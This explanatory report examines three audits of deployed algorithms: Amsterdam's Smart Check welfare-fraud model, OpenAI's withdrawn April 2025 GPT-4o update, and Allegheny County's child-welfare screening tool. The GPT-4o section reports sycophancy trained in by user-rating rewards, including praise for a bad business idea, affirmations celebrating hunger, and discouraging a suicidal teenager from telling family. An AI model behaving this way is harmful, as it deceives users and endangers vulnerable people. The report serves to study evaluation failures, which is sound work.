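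The first model's error rates pointed in opposite directions, depending on the measure. Numbers of people make the reason easier to see, and also reveal how many cases the model missed. For example, the model flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong, which makes 137 people. (Rounding makes some totals differ by one.)

| Out of 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
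|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Worth investigating, but missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

Investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones. A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was therefore more likely to be correct, even though the model wrongly flagged more people in that group.

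The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, which is the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, the proportion of flags that are mistaken, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency and not its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

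This is a reasonable choice, but it does not treat honest applicants in the two groups equally. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 had nothing to investigate, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. An honest Dutch applicant would then have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance. If the number of correct flags had stayed the same, the gap in the false discovery rate would also have widened, from about 6 percentage points to 12.

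Lighthouse Reports found that this second gap did grow when the city corrected the model. But it goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A model can improve on several definitions at once even if it can't fully satisfy them all. In this example, wrongly flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would also have brought the two groups' overall flagging rates closer together.

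### How reweighting works

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. In the standard method, by the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, each case receives a weight:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both.

The top line is the share we would expect if group and label were unrelated. Each case counts for more than one if its combination of group and label is rarer than that, and for less than one if it is more common. The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 training cases, half of which are worth investigating.

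| Training cases | Actual number | Number expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 300 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 300 | 0.91 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 230 | 200 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 170 | 200 | 1.18 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate signs of a non-Western background with risk. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions but did not address other biases.

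Reweighting breaks the link between group and label in the training data without using the model's errors, so developers have to check afterwards whether the errors have become more equal. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on errors across 3,000 simulated datasets. It brought the two groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group where cases were more common. When that group was a minority, the model missed 6 percentage points more of that group's cases, which accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

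The simulations concern medical screening, where people are harmed by being missed, whereas welfare applicants are harmed by being flagged. Amsterdam therefore wanted fewer flags for non-Western applicants. The warning still applies to applicants with Western nationalities, because reweighting raises their scores and some of the extra flags will be wrong.

The correction seemed to work on the 2022 trial data, where the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and people without children grew. The city did not notice the effect on parents because, as a spokesperson later said, its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

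### The live pilot

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, in which the city explained Smart Check to residents, gives the pilot's dates as April to July 2023. The city's research platform gives April to August. The register entry describes the pilot as still under way, so it may have lasted a month longer than planned. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, but the city's documents are the better authority for the April start.

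The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee first checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a colleague then investigated, and an employee of another department made the decision. The city also trained staff not to rely too much on the model.

According to the pre-pilot register entry, the model selected cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that, in the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly increased, and they were about as likely to find a problem as when caseworkers selected the cases. On these figures, Smart Check met none of its four aims.

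The research platform reports more favourably that the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. If the city investigated more people and each investigation was as likely as before to find nothing, the number of needless investigations must have risen. Perhaps the evaluation counted errors only after the enforcement employee had rejected the weakest flags. Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight here because it published its code and the totals behind its analysis, whereas the platform gives only a brief summary.

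The sources also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry fits the second version better, because it describes staff checking applications after the model has labelled them. If that version is correct, the caseworkers' figures came from an earlier period with different applicants, which weakens the comparison.

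### Why the bias reversed

Investigations probably rose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. The developers had trained the model on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so it was likely to flag too many ordinary applications as suspicious.

The first model's figures for Dutch applicants show how strong this effect can be. The model flagged 44% of the cases that deserved investigation and 26% of those that did not. If only 70 applicants in 1,000 deserved investigation, the same model would flag 31 people correctly and about 240 wrongly, and its false discovery rate would rise from 40% to 89%. Smart Check did much better than this in the pilot, but a developer can't assume that a false discovery rate measured on one mix of cases will hold for another.

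Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this problem. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city had fitted it to a particular difference between Western and non-Western cases, and if that difference was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the same correction would have been too strong. That would explain the change in errors by nationality. But the errors by gender also reversed, from men to women, and the city had not corrected for gender. Overcorrection can't fully explain the results unless the weights affected men and women indirectly, and in the 2022 trial the weights had left the gender gap in place.

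The applicants may also have changed in other ways between 2021 and 2023, and the standard for what counted as an error may have changed too. Experts in the trial re-examined old files and nothing depended on the answer, while staff in the pilot judged live cases and knew that the model had flagged them. The model's errors in the pilot fell on women and Dutch nationals, just as the caseworkers' errors had. This might mean that staff who handle live cases find fewer problems among these groups, whether the model or a caseworker flagged the case, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

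The city could narrow down the explanations by running the original model on the pilot applications to see how much of the reversal came from reweighting. It could also have other investigators judge a sample of the pilot cases, without knowing who or what had flagged them, to see whether the standard had shifted. It would still need to rule out chance as the cause of the reversal.

### What 1,600 applications can establish

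Suppose that half of the pilot's 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and, at a rate 22% higher, 98 women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap of at least 18 people in about one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 160 and 195, and chance would produce a gap that large in only about one pilot in 30. The same 22% difference can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence that the model treats men and women differently, depending on how many people were wrongly flagged.

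Bias against smaller groups is much harder to detect. Hans de Zwart, a researcher and former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, advised the city on its AI systems. He warned in a letter that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants in general while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A group that makes up 5% of the pilot would have only 80 people. If the model wrongly flags 10% of applicants, we would expect 8 errors in this group, but chance could plausibly produce anywhere from 3 to 13. If the group's risk of being wrongly flagged were 50% higher than everyone else's, we would expect about 12 errors, which is still within that range, so the pilot would probably not reveal the difference.

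Auditors can check more groups, but every extra comparison is another opportunity for a false alarm. Lighthouse Reports looked at eight demographic divisions. If each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a gap that wasn't really there, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. (They were not independent, as three of them divided the same people by age.)

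De Koning wanted to continue testing for about 12 months. At the pilot's pace, this would have quadrupled the total to roughly 6,400 applications and halved the margin of error. The larger sample would have helped with comparing men and women, but much less with the groups de Zwart had in mind. Every extra applicant would also have risked a needless investigation for the sake of the test.

The city could have avoided most of that risk by letting caseworkers select applications for investigation while the model scored the same applications in the background. This would have combined the trial's safety with the pilot's up-to-date cases, and supplied the missing comparison with caseworkers. It would not have shown how staff respond to a flag, which requires a live pilot, or revealed the cases that both the model and the caseworkers missed. To find those, investigators would have to check some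 applications at random, which would mean investigating people nobody suspected.

The alderman would continue only if it was certain that Smart Check would not cause unintended discrimination. This condition is an extreme form of the presumption of non-compliance that Cen and Alur describe. It protects applicants well, but no pilot could have met it, however long it ran, so the city would have had to stop Smart Check unless it relaxed the condition.

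### An audit by remote control

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for code and documents in January 2023, before the pilot. The city complied at once and supplied several versions of the model. But European data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' individual records, so the journalists could not calculate the model's errors themselves.

To get around this, they agreed that the journalists would write the test code and city officials would run it on the real records. The officials sent back only totals, which gave the numbers of right and wrong flags for each group. The totals covered the training data, the 2022 trial and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as, to the newsroom's knowledge, the first of its kind.

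Working with the city was slow. The city also held all the evidence for the audit of its own system, so officials could have altered or invented the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports.

Reproducing the results was a bigger problem. When the city re-ran its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. A model usually does better on cases it has already seen, so if training cases end up in the test set, the results will look too good. The totals for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions. A developer can prevent much of this by saving a list of the cases in each set.

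Totals also limit the questions an outside auditor can ask. An auditor can't calculate totals for non-Dutch women from separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants, so each new combination requires another request. Some of these groups would be so small that their totals might identify people.

Rotterdam is a useful contrast. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model with 315 inputs to rank every welfare recipient in the city, and referred the top-scoring 10% for investigation. The inputs included age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The developers had written a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scorers, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

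The journalists obtained Rotterdam's model and its training records, which the city had accidentally left in the source code of some charts. They could therefore change one detail at a time and see how the scores changed. For instance, they compared the scores when everyone in the data was listed as a man with the scores when everyone was listed as a woman. But they had no accuracy figures for different groups, so they could show whom the model flagged but not whether those people were wrongly flagged. In Amsterdam they could count how many people were wrongly flagged but could not see the individual records. A full audit would need both kinds of access.

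### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop the project. He argued that nobody had shown Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced the end of the project later that month, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024.

Sources differ on these dates. The research platform gives no year for the vote and says the evaluation was presented before it, in February 2023, which was before the pilot. The year must be a mistake for 2024, since Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) dates the platform's account to July 2024. *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, and the Max Planck Society puts it in 2025. Both conflict with the city's record and with Lighthouse Reports' own methodology, which gives late November 2023.

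The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, when it had already been in development for years. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

People still disagree about whether governments should use risk profiling. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), written for the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, came out in the same month as the alderman's announcement. It advised that cities may use risk profiles to re-examine people already on welfare, but only under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for public bodies to stop using them even before a ban takes effect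 (Van Trigt, 2026).

Amsterdam went back to selection by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

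## A chatbot update that passed its tests and was withdrawn: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered its ChatGPT chatbot, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI had launched the update largely because its live test went well, whereas Amsterdam had stopped Smart Check after a disappointing live pilot.

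OpenAI published two accounts of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

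| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released the previous version of GPT-4o, known internally as GG |
| 11 April | Issued an edition of its behaviour rules that told models not to flatter |
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update, known internally as HH |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) |
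| Monday 28 April | Began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April and 2 May | Published its two accounts |

### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI starts from a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The criteria include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

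A simplified formula shows how such an addition can change a model's behaviour:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings,

where w is the weight on the ratings. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) With w at 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The preference flips when w passes one third, although nobody has told the model to flatter and the main signal still favours frankness.

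OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The changes also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, so an auditor who reviewed them one at a time might have approved them all.

The company called this an early assessment, and it remains plausible but not demonstrated. It fits other research by Sharma and colleagues, who, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), had traced similar behaviour in chatbots to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. OpenAI could settle the matter for HH by retraining the update without the ratings signal and comparing the two versions.

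### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH, then stood out in a live comparison.

| Check | What it could detect | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Weaknesses in maths, coding, general chat and those aspects of personality that somebody had written a test for | Generally good |
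| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Odd behaviour that no test covered | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Live comparison with a small number of users | Which version users preferred, rated highly and returned to | Good |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned deliberate misuse rather than ordinary requests, such as asking for an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

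The last check was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version, leaves others on the old one and compares the two groups. Like a pilot, this is already deployment on a small scale. It is a good way to learn what users like on average over a short period. But OpenAI judged the result partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the update to earn better ratings. A good score was therefore evidence that the training had worked, but only weak evidence that the answers were good for users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to HH daily. Users may have returned because the model was more useful, or only because they enjoyed being praised.

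OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, OpenAI needed a better way to record objections as well as a better test.

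The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision. The testers could not say how common the problem was, while the A/B test gave managers figures they could compare, and such figures tend to carry more weight even when they measure the wrong thing.

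### A published rule that no test covered

The 11 April edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). It says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a user who asks for criticism should get some. In one of its examples, an answer breaks the rule by praising a haiku without mentioning that it doesn't follow the usual syllable pattern.

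OpenAI had set itself an expectation about sycophancy and even had some sample test cases, but none of its release tests tracked it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work had not become part of the launch process. An in-house auditor could have found this gap in the checks without running the model, by listing every rule in the Model Spec beside the test that measured it and looking for rules that had no test.

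One objection is that the episode is weak evidence about the limits of testing before release, because a better test would have caught the problem. Much of this is true. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues had used automatically generated tests to show that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues then studied five chatbots on free-form tasks.

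The flattery was also easy to find, since users complained almost immediately. If HH had flattered inappropriately in only 5% of the relevant conversations, a test of just 100 such conversations would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one example.

Detecting the update's sycophancy required the right kind of test. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes SycophancyEval, which checks whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A model could pass that test and still praise every business plan. ELEPHANT, introduced in 2025, is closer to the April problem because it tests for excessive validation, evasive advice and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing, partly with questions in which people ask whether they behaved badly. *PARROT* (2025) describes another benchmark, Syco-bench, whose separate tests correlate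 only weakly with one another (r < 0.3), so passing one is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

There is also no settled way to score sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identified five main ways of measuring it and found that researchers rarely ask people whether a response seems sycophantic, even though sycophancy is about winning human approval. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports that measured sycophancy can change substantially when the user's message is worded as a question instead of an assertion.

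The choice of baseline would also have mattered. After the withdrawal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A test that only checked whether a new version was worse than the current one might have stopped HH but would have left GG in place. OpenAI restored GG anyway, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In its first account, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", which was true only in comparison with HH.

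So a better test would very probably have caught the blatant flattery, provided OpenAI had also set a limit and let a breach override the A/B results. The objection is much weaker for harms that build up slowly or affect few people.

### What only use revealed

The first evidence came from public complaints. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The people who complained were effectively outside auditors with black-box access. Their job was harder because OpenAI, expecting a subtle change, had said little about it in the release notes.

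A staged release, in which a company widens access gradually and checks the results at each stage, would have exposed fewer people. OpenAI expanded the update from a small comparison to all users in about two days, then monitored it over the weekend. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so pausing at 1% of them would still have included about 5 million people, probably enough for the same complaints to appear.

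Long conversations are harder to test in this way. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) notes that earlier studies focused on single exchanges about facts, whereas a model may give in gradually under pressure from a user. It introduced SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position over several turns. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT since March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued OpenAI that August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

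Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for most of these cases, because it was available for only a few days and many of the conversations lasted weeks or months. The cases also don't establish how many of these people would have had a crisis without the chatbot. But they do show a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Altman and other leaders had received a run of strange emails in March from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

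A study that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024 had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, the result was a reason not to treat extra use in an A/B test as a clear success.

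By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. The Raine case will put chatbot sycophancy before a jury, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states have also sued the company over how ChatGPT earns trust and responds to vulnerable people. These are allegations, and they concern ChatGPT in general more than the April 2025 update.

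### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a company tests 5,000 conversations for a serious failure and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

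Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 conversations, the upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Over 100 million conversations, that allows up to 60,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't confirm that. To bring the bound down to 100 failures, the company would need 3 million test conversations without a failure.

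All this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations people will have, and that the grader recognises every failure. A test made of single questions meets neither condition when a harm develops over weeks. The way people use a chatbot also changes. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many users now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Even a random sample of old conversations would have missed this distribution shift.

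Companies can compensate by deliberately testing hard cases, as OpenAI does with conversations that earlier models handled badly. As with the photo booth's hand-picked photographs, the failure rate on these cases does not apply to ordinary use. A test without failures is also evidence only about the situations tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, about a different set of tests on whether the model obeys restrictions, that observing no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

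Small A/B tests have the same problem. In autumn 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such users. Even if a new version made all seven worse, the average rating would barely change, and some of the seven might give it a thumbs-up.

### What OpenAI changed, and what later models show

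In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a release. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers may notice many problems, but people who sign up to give feedback are unlikely to resemble users in crisis.

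GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic by the company's own measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had kept the A/B tests and added a direct measure of sycophancy, which the April test had lacked.

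These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects. Outside experts agreed that the new model was safer. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

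OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released in October 2025. It reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, and added tests for emotional reliance and for users who may be experiencing delusions. OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and also in October the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

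By 2026 OpenAI was also testing long conversations. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who react to the model's replies, so conversations can develop in different directions, and a grader that checks every reply rather than only the last. Tests for sycophancy itself have become common in research, but OpenAI does not yet consistently publish them. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default models released that August, has sections on emotional reliance and self-harm but none on sycophancy, though the company may still test for it internally.

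The August release was also somewhat hard to reconcile with the promise of May 2025. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during live experiments, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

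This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025 because the live experiments checked for harmful responses as well as user satisfaction. The simulations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than the May version, which had scored 85.2%. But a live experiment can easily miss a change in how often a rare problem occurs. If bad replies rose from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 3 in 100,000, a sample of 50,000 would contain an average of 0.5 before the change and 1.5 after it, a difference too small to detect.

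## A child-welfare risk score in use: Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. It is a real counterpart of the child-abuse screening tool that Raji and colleagues invented for their framework. It has been in use far longer than Smart Check or OpenAI's April 2025 update, so researchers could study thousands of decisions by staff who saw a score and were free to ignore it.

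### From a phone call to a score

A teacher or relative worried about a child calls a hotline. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), a call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's records and assesses the risk of harm. The screening staff then either open an investigation or take the report no further.

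State law requires an investigation when the allegation is physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, and the tool is meant for these. They made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019).

The first version of the tool combined two models (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. The developers built them from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. The inputs covered earlier contact with child welfare,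 criminal records, mental health and addiction services, and public benefits.

Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score of any child on the report. If a child scored 18 or more on the foster care model, the tool marked an investigation as mandatory, but a supervisor could overrule it.

The county has since changed both the model and the rules. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that it stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Under the rules it describes, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least 7. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. Investigators never see the score.

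### Approval before launch

The county hired Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, to review the ethics of the planned design, and they approved it. In its published response, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) agreed with them that not using the most accurate way of predicting risk would be ethically questionable.

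This approval depended on the tool being more accurate than the decisions staff were already making. As the review published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018) acknowledges, the approval also depended on the reviewers having understood the tool correctly. The tool's relative accuracy was harder to check than the reviewers' understanding, which an auditor could check at once but would have to check again whenever the design changed.

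Developers usually test such a model on old cases, comparing the scores children would have received with what later happened to them. The county's research summary describes a test of a similar model in California. Among the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked out by the state's existing risk assessment. Old records also suggested that Allegheny's screeners had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

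These are good reasons to try a model, but foster care is an imperfect measure of danger. Besides the problem of selective outcomes, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can change the outcome the model predicts. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, a correct warning will look like a false positive in the records. If nobody investigates, a child in danger may stay at home and look like a true negative.

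### Whose standards

The county aimed to overlook fewer children at risk, carry out fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment was unlikely, and have screeners use its data more consistently.

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) is based on seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants feared that predictive models would widen surveillance and repeat past racism. They wanted the models to leave out demographic details and postal codes, and wanted affected families to have more say. Some thought the money would do more good if the county gave it to families.

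The county replied that many of these concerns did not appear justified. It noted that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence of shrinking racial gaps, and that some complaints were about child welfare in general. The evidence about racial gaps is relevant to the charge of racism, but not to the demands about money and a say in decisions.

Federal law also forbids public bodies from discriminating by race or disability. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) cites an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool. The outcome of that scrutiny is unclear.

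### Before and after

The county commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, both at Stanford University, to measure the tool's effects. They compared 31,190 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with 33,966 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of use because the county had changed the rules on which reports received a score.

| Measure | Before | After |
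|---|---|---|
| Share of children investigated | 48.23% | 46.19% |
| Investigations followed by further action or a new report within 60 days | 42.85% | 46.61% |
| The same, for white children | 39.26% | 46.35% |
| The same, for Black children | 47.28% | 47.47% |
| Children not investigated who had no new report within 60 days | 85.02% | 84.25% |

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince treated the second measure as the accuracy of decisions to investigate. This definition is generous, because an investigation that found nothing still counted as accurate if somebody called again a month later, even if that caller was mistaken.

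A simple comparison of averages can also confuse an effect with a trend that was already under way. The evaluators therefore used an interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the monthly figures before a change and another to those after it. In simplified form:

rate in month t = a + b × t + c × P + d × P × (months since launch),

where P is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. The jump at launch is c, and d is the change in slope. For the accuracy of investigations, c was 10.19 percentage points and d was −0.28 points a month. The estimated benefit thus shrank from about 10 points to 6 within 15 months, although the change in slope could be due to chance.

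The average number of investigations was lower after the launch than before it. But the number had already been falling, and it largely stopped falling once the tool was in use, so by the same method, the county might have investigated fewer families without the tool.

The evaluators estimated that staff correctly chose about 24 more children a month for investigation, almost all of them white. Investigations of Black children had previously been more likely to lead to further action, so the rates for the two groups became nearly equal. Whether this made the system fairer depends on the true rates of maltreatment in each group, which nobody knows. The evaluators found no significant improvement in consistency, the county's third aim, among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

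Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince called the tool's overall effect modest and positive, but they could not fully separate it from the effects of other changes the county made at the same time. For example, the county had required home visits for reports involving children under 7, and it lowered this limit to 4.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

Auditors can't tell from a model's average effect whether staff notice its mistakes. The county had hired Hornby Zeller Associates to study how the tool was introduced. The firm's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) includes surveys of staff, but surveys can't show what staff do when a score is wrong.

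A technical fault let researchers study how screeners responded to incorrect scores. Some database queries had been returning zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none, and screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 reports. This is a natural experiment, in which researchers use an event they did not arrange. Deliberately showing screeners false scores about real children would have been unethical, and staff might behave differently in a laboratory.

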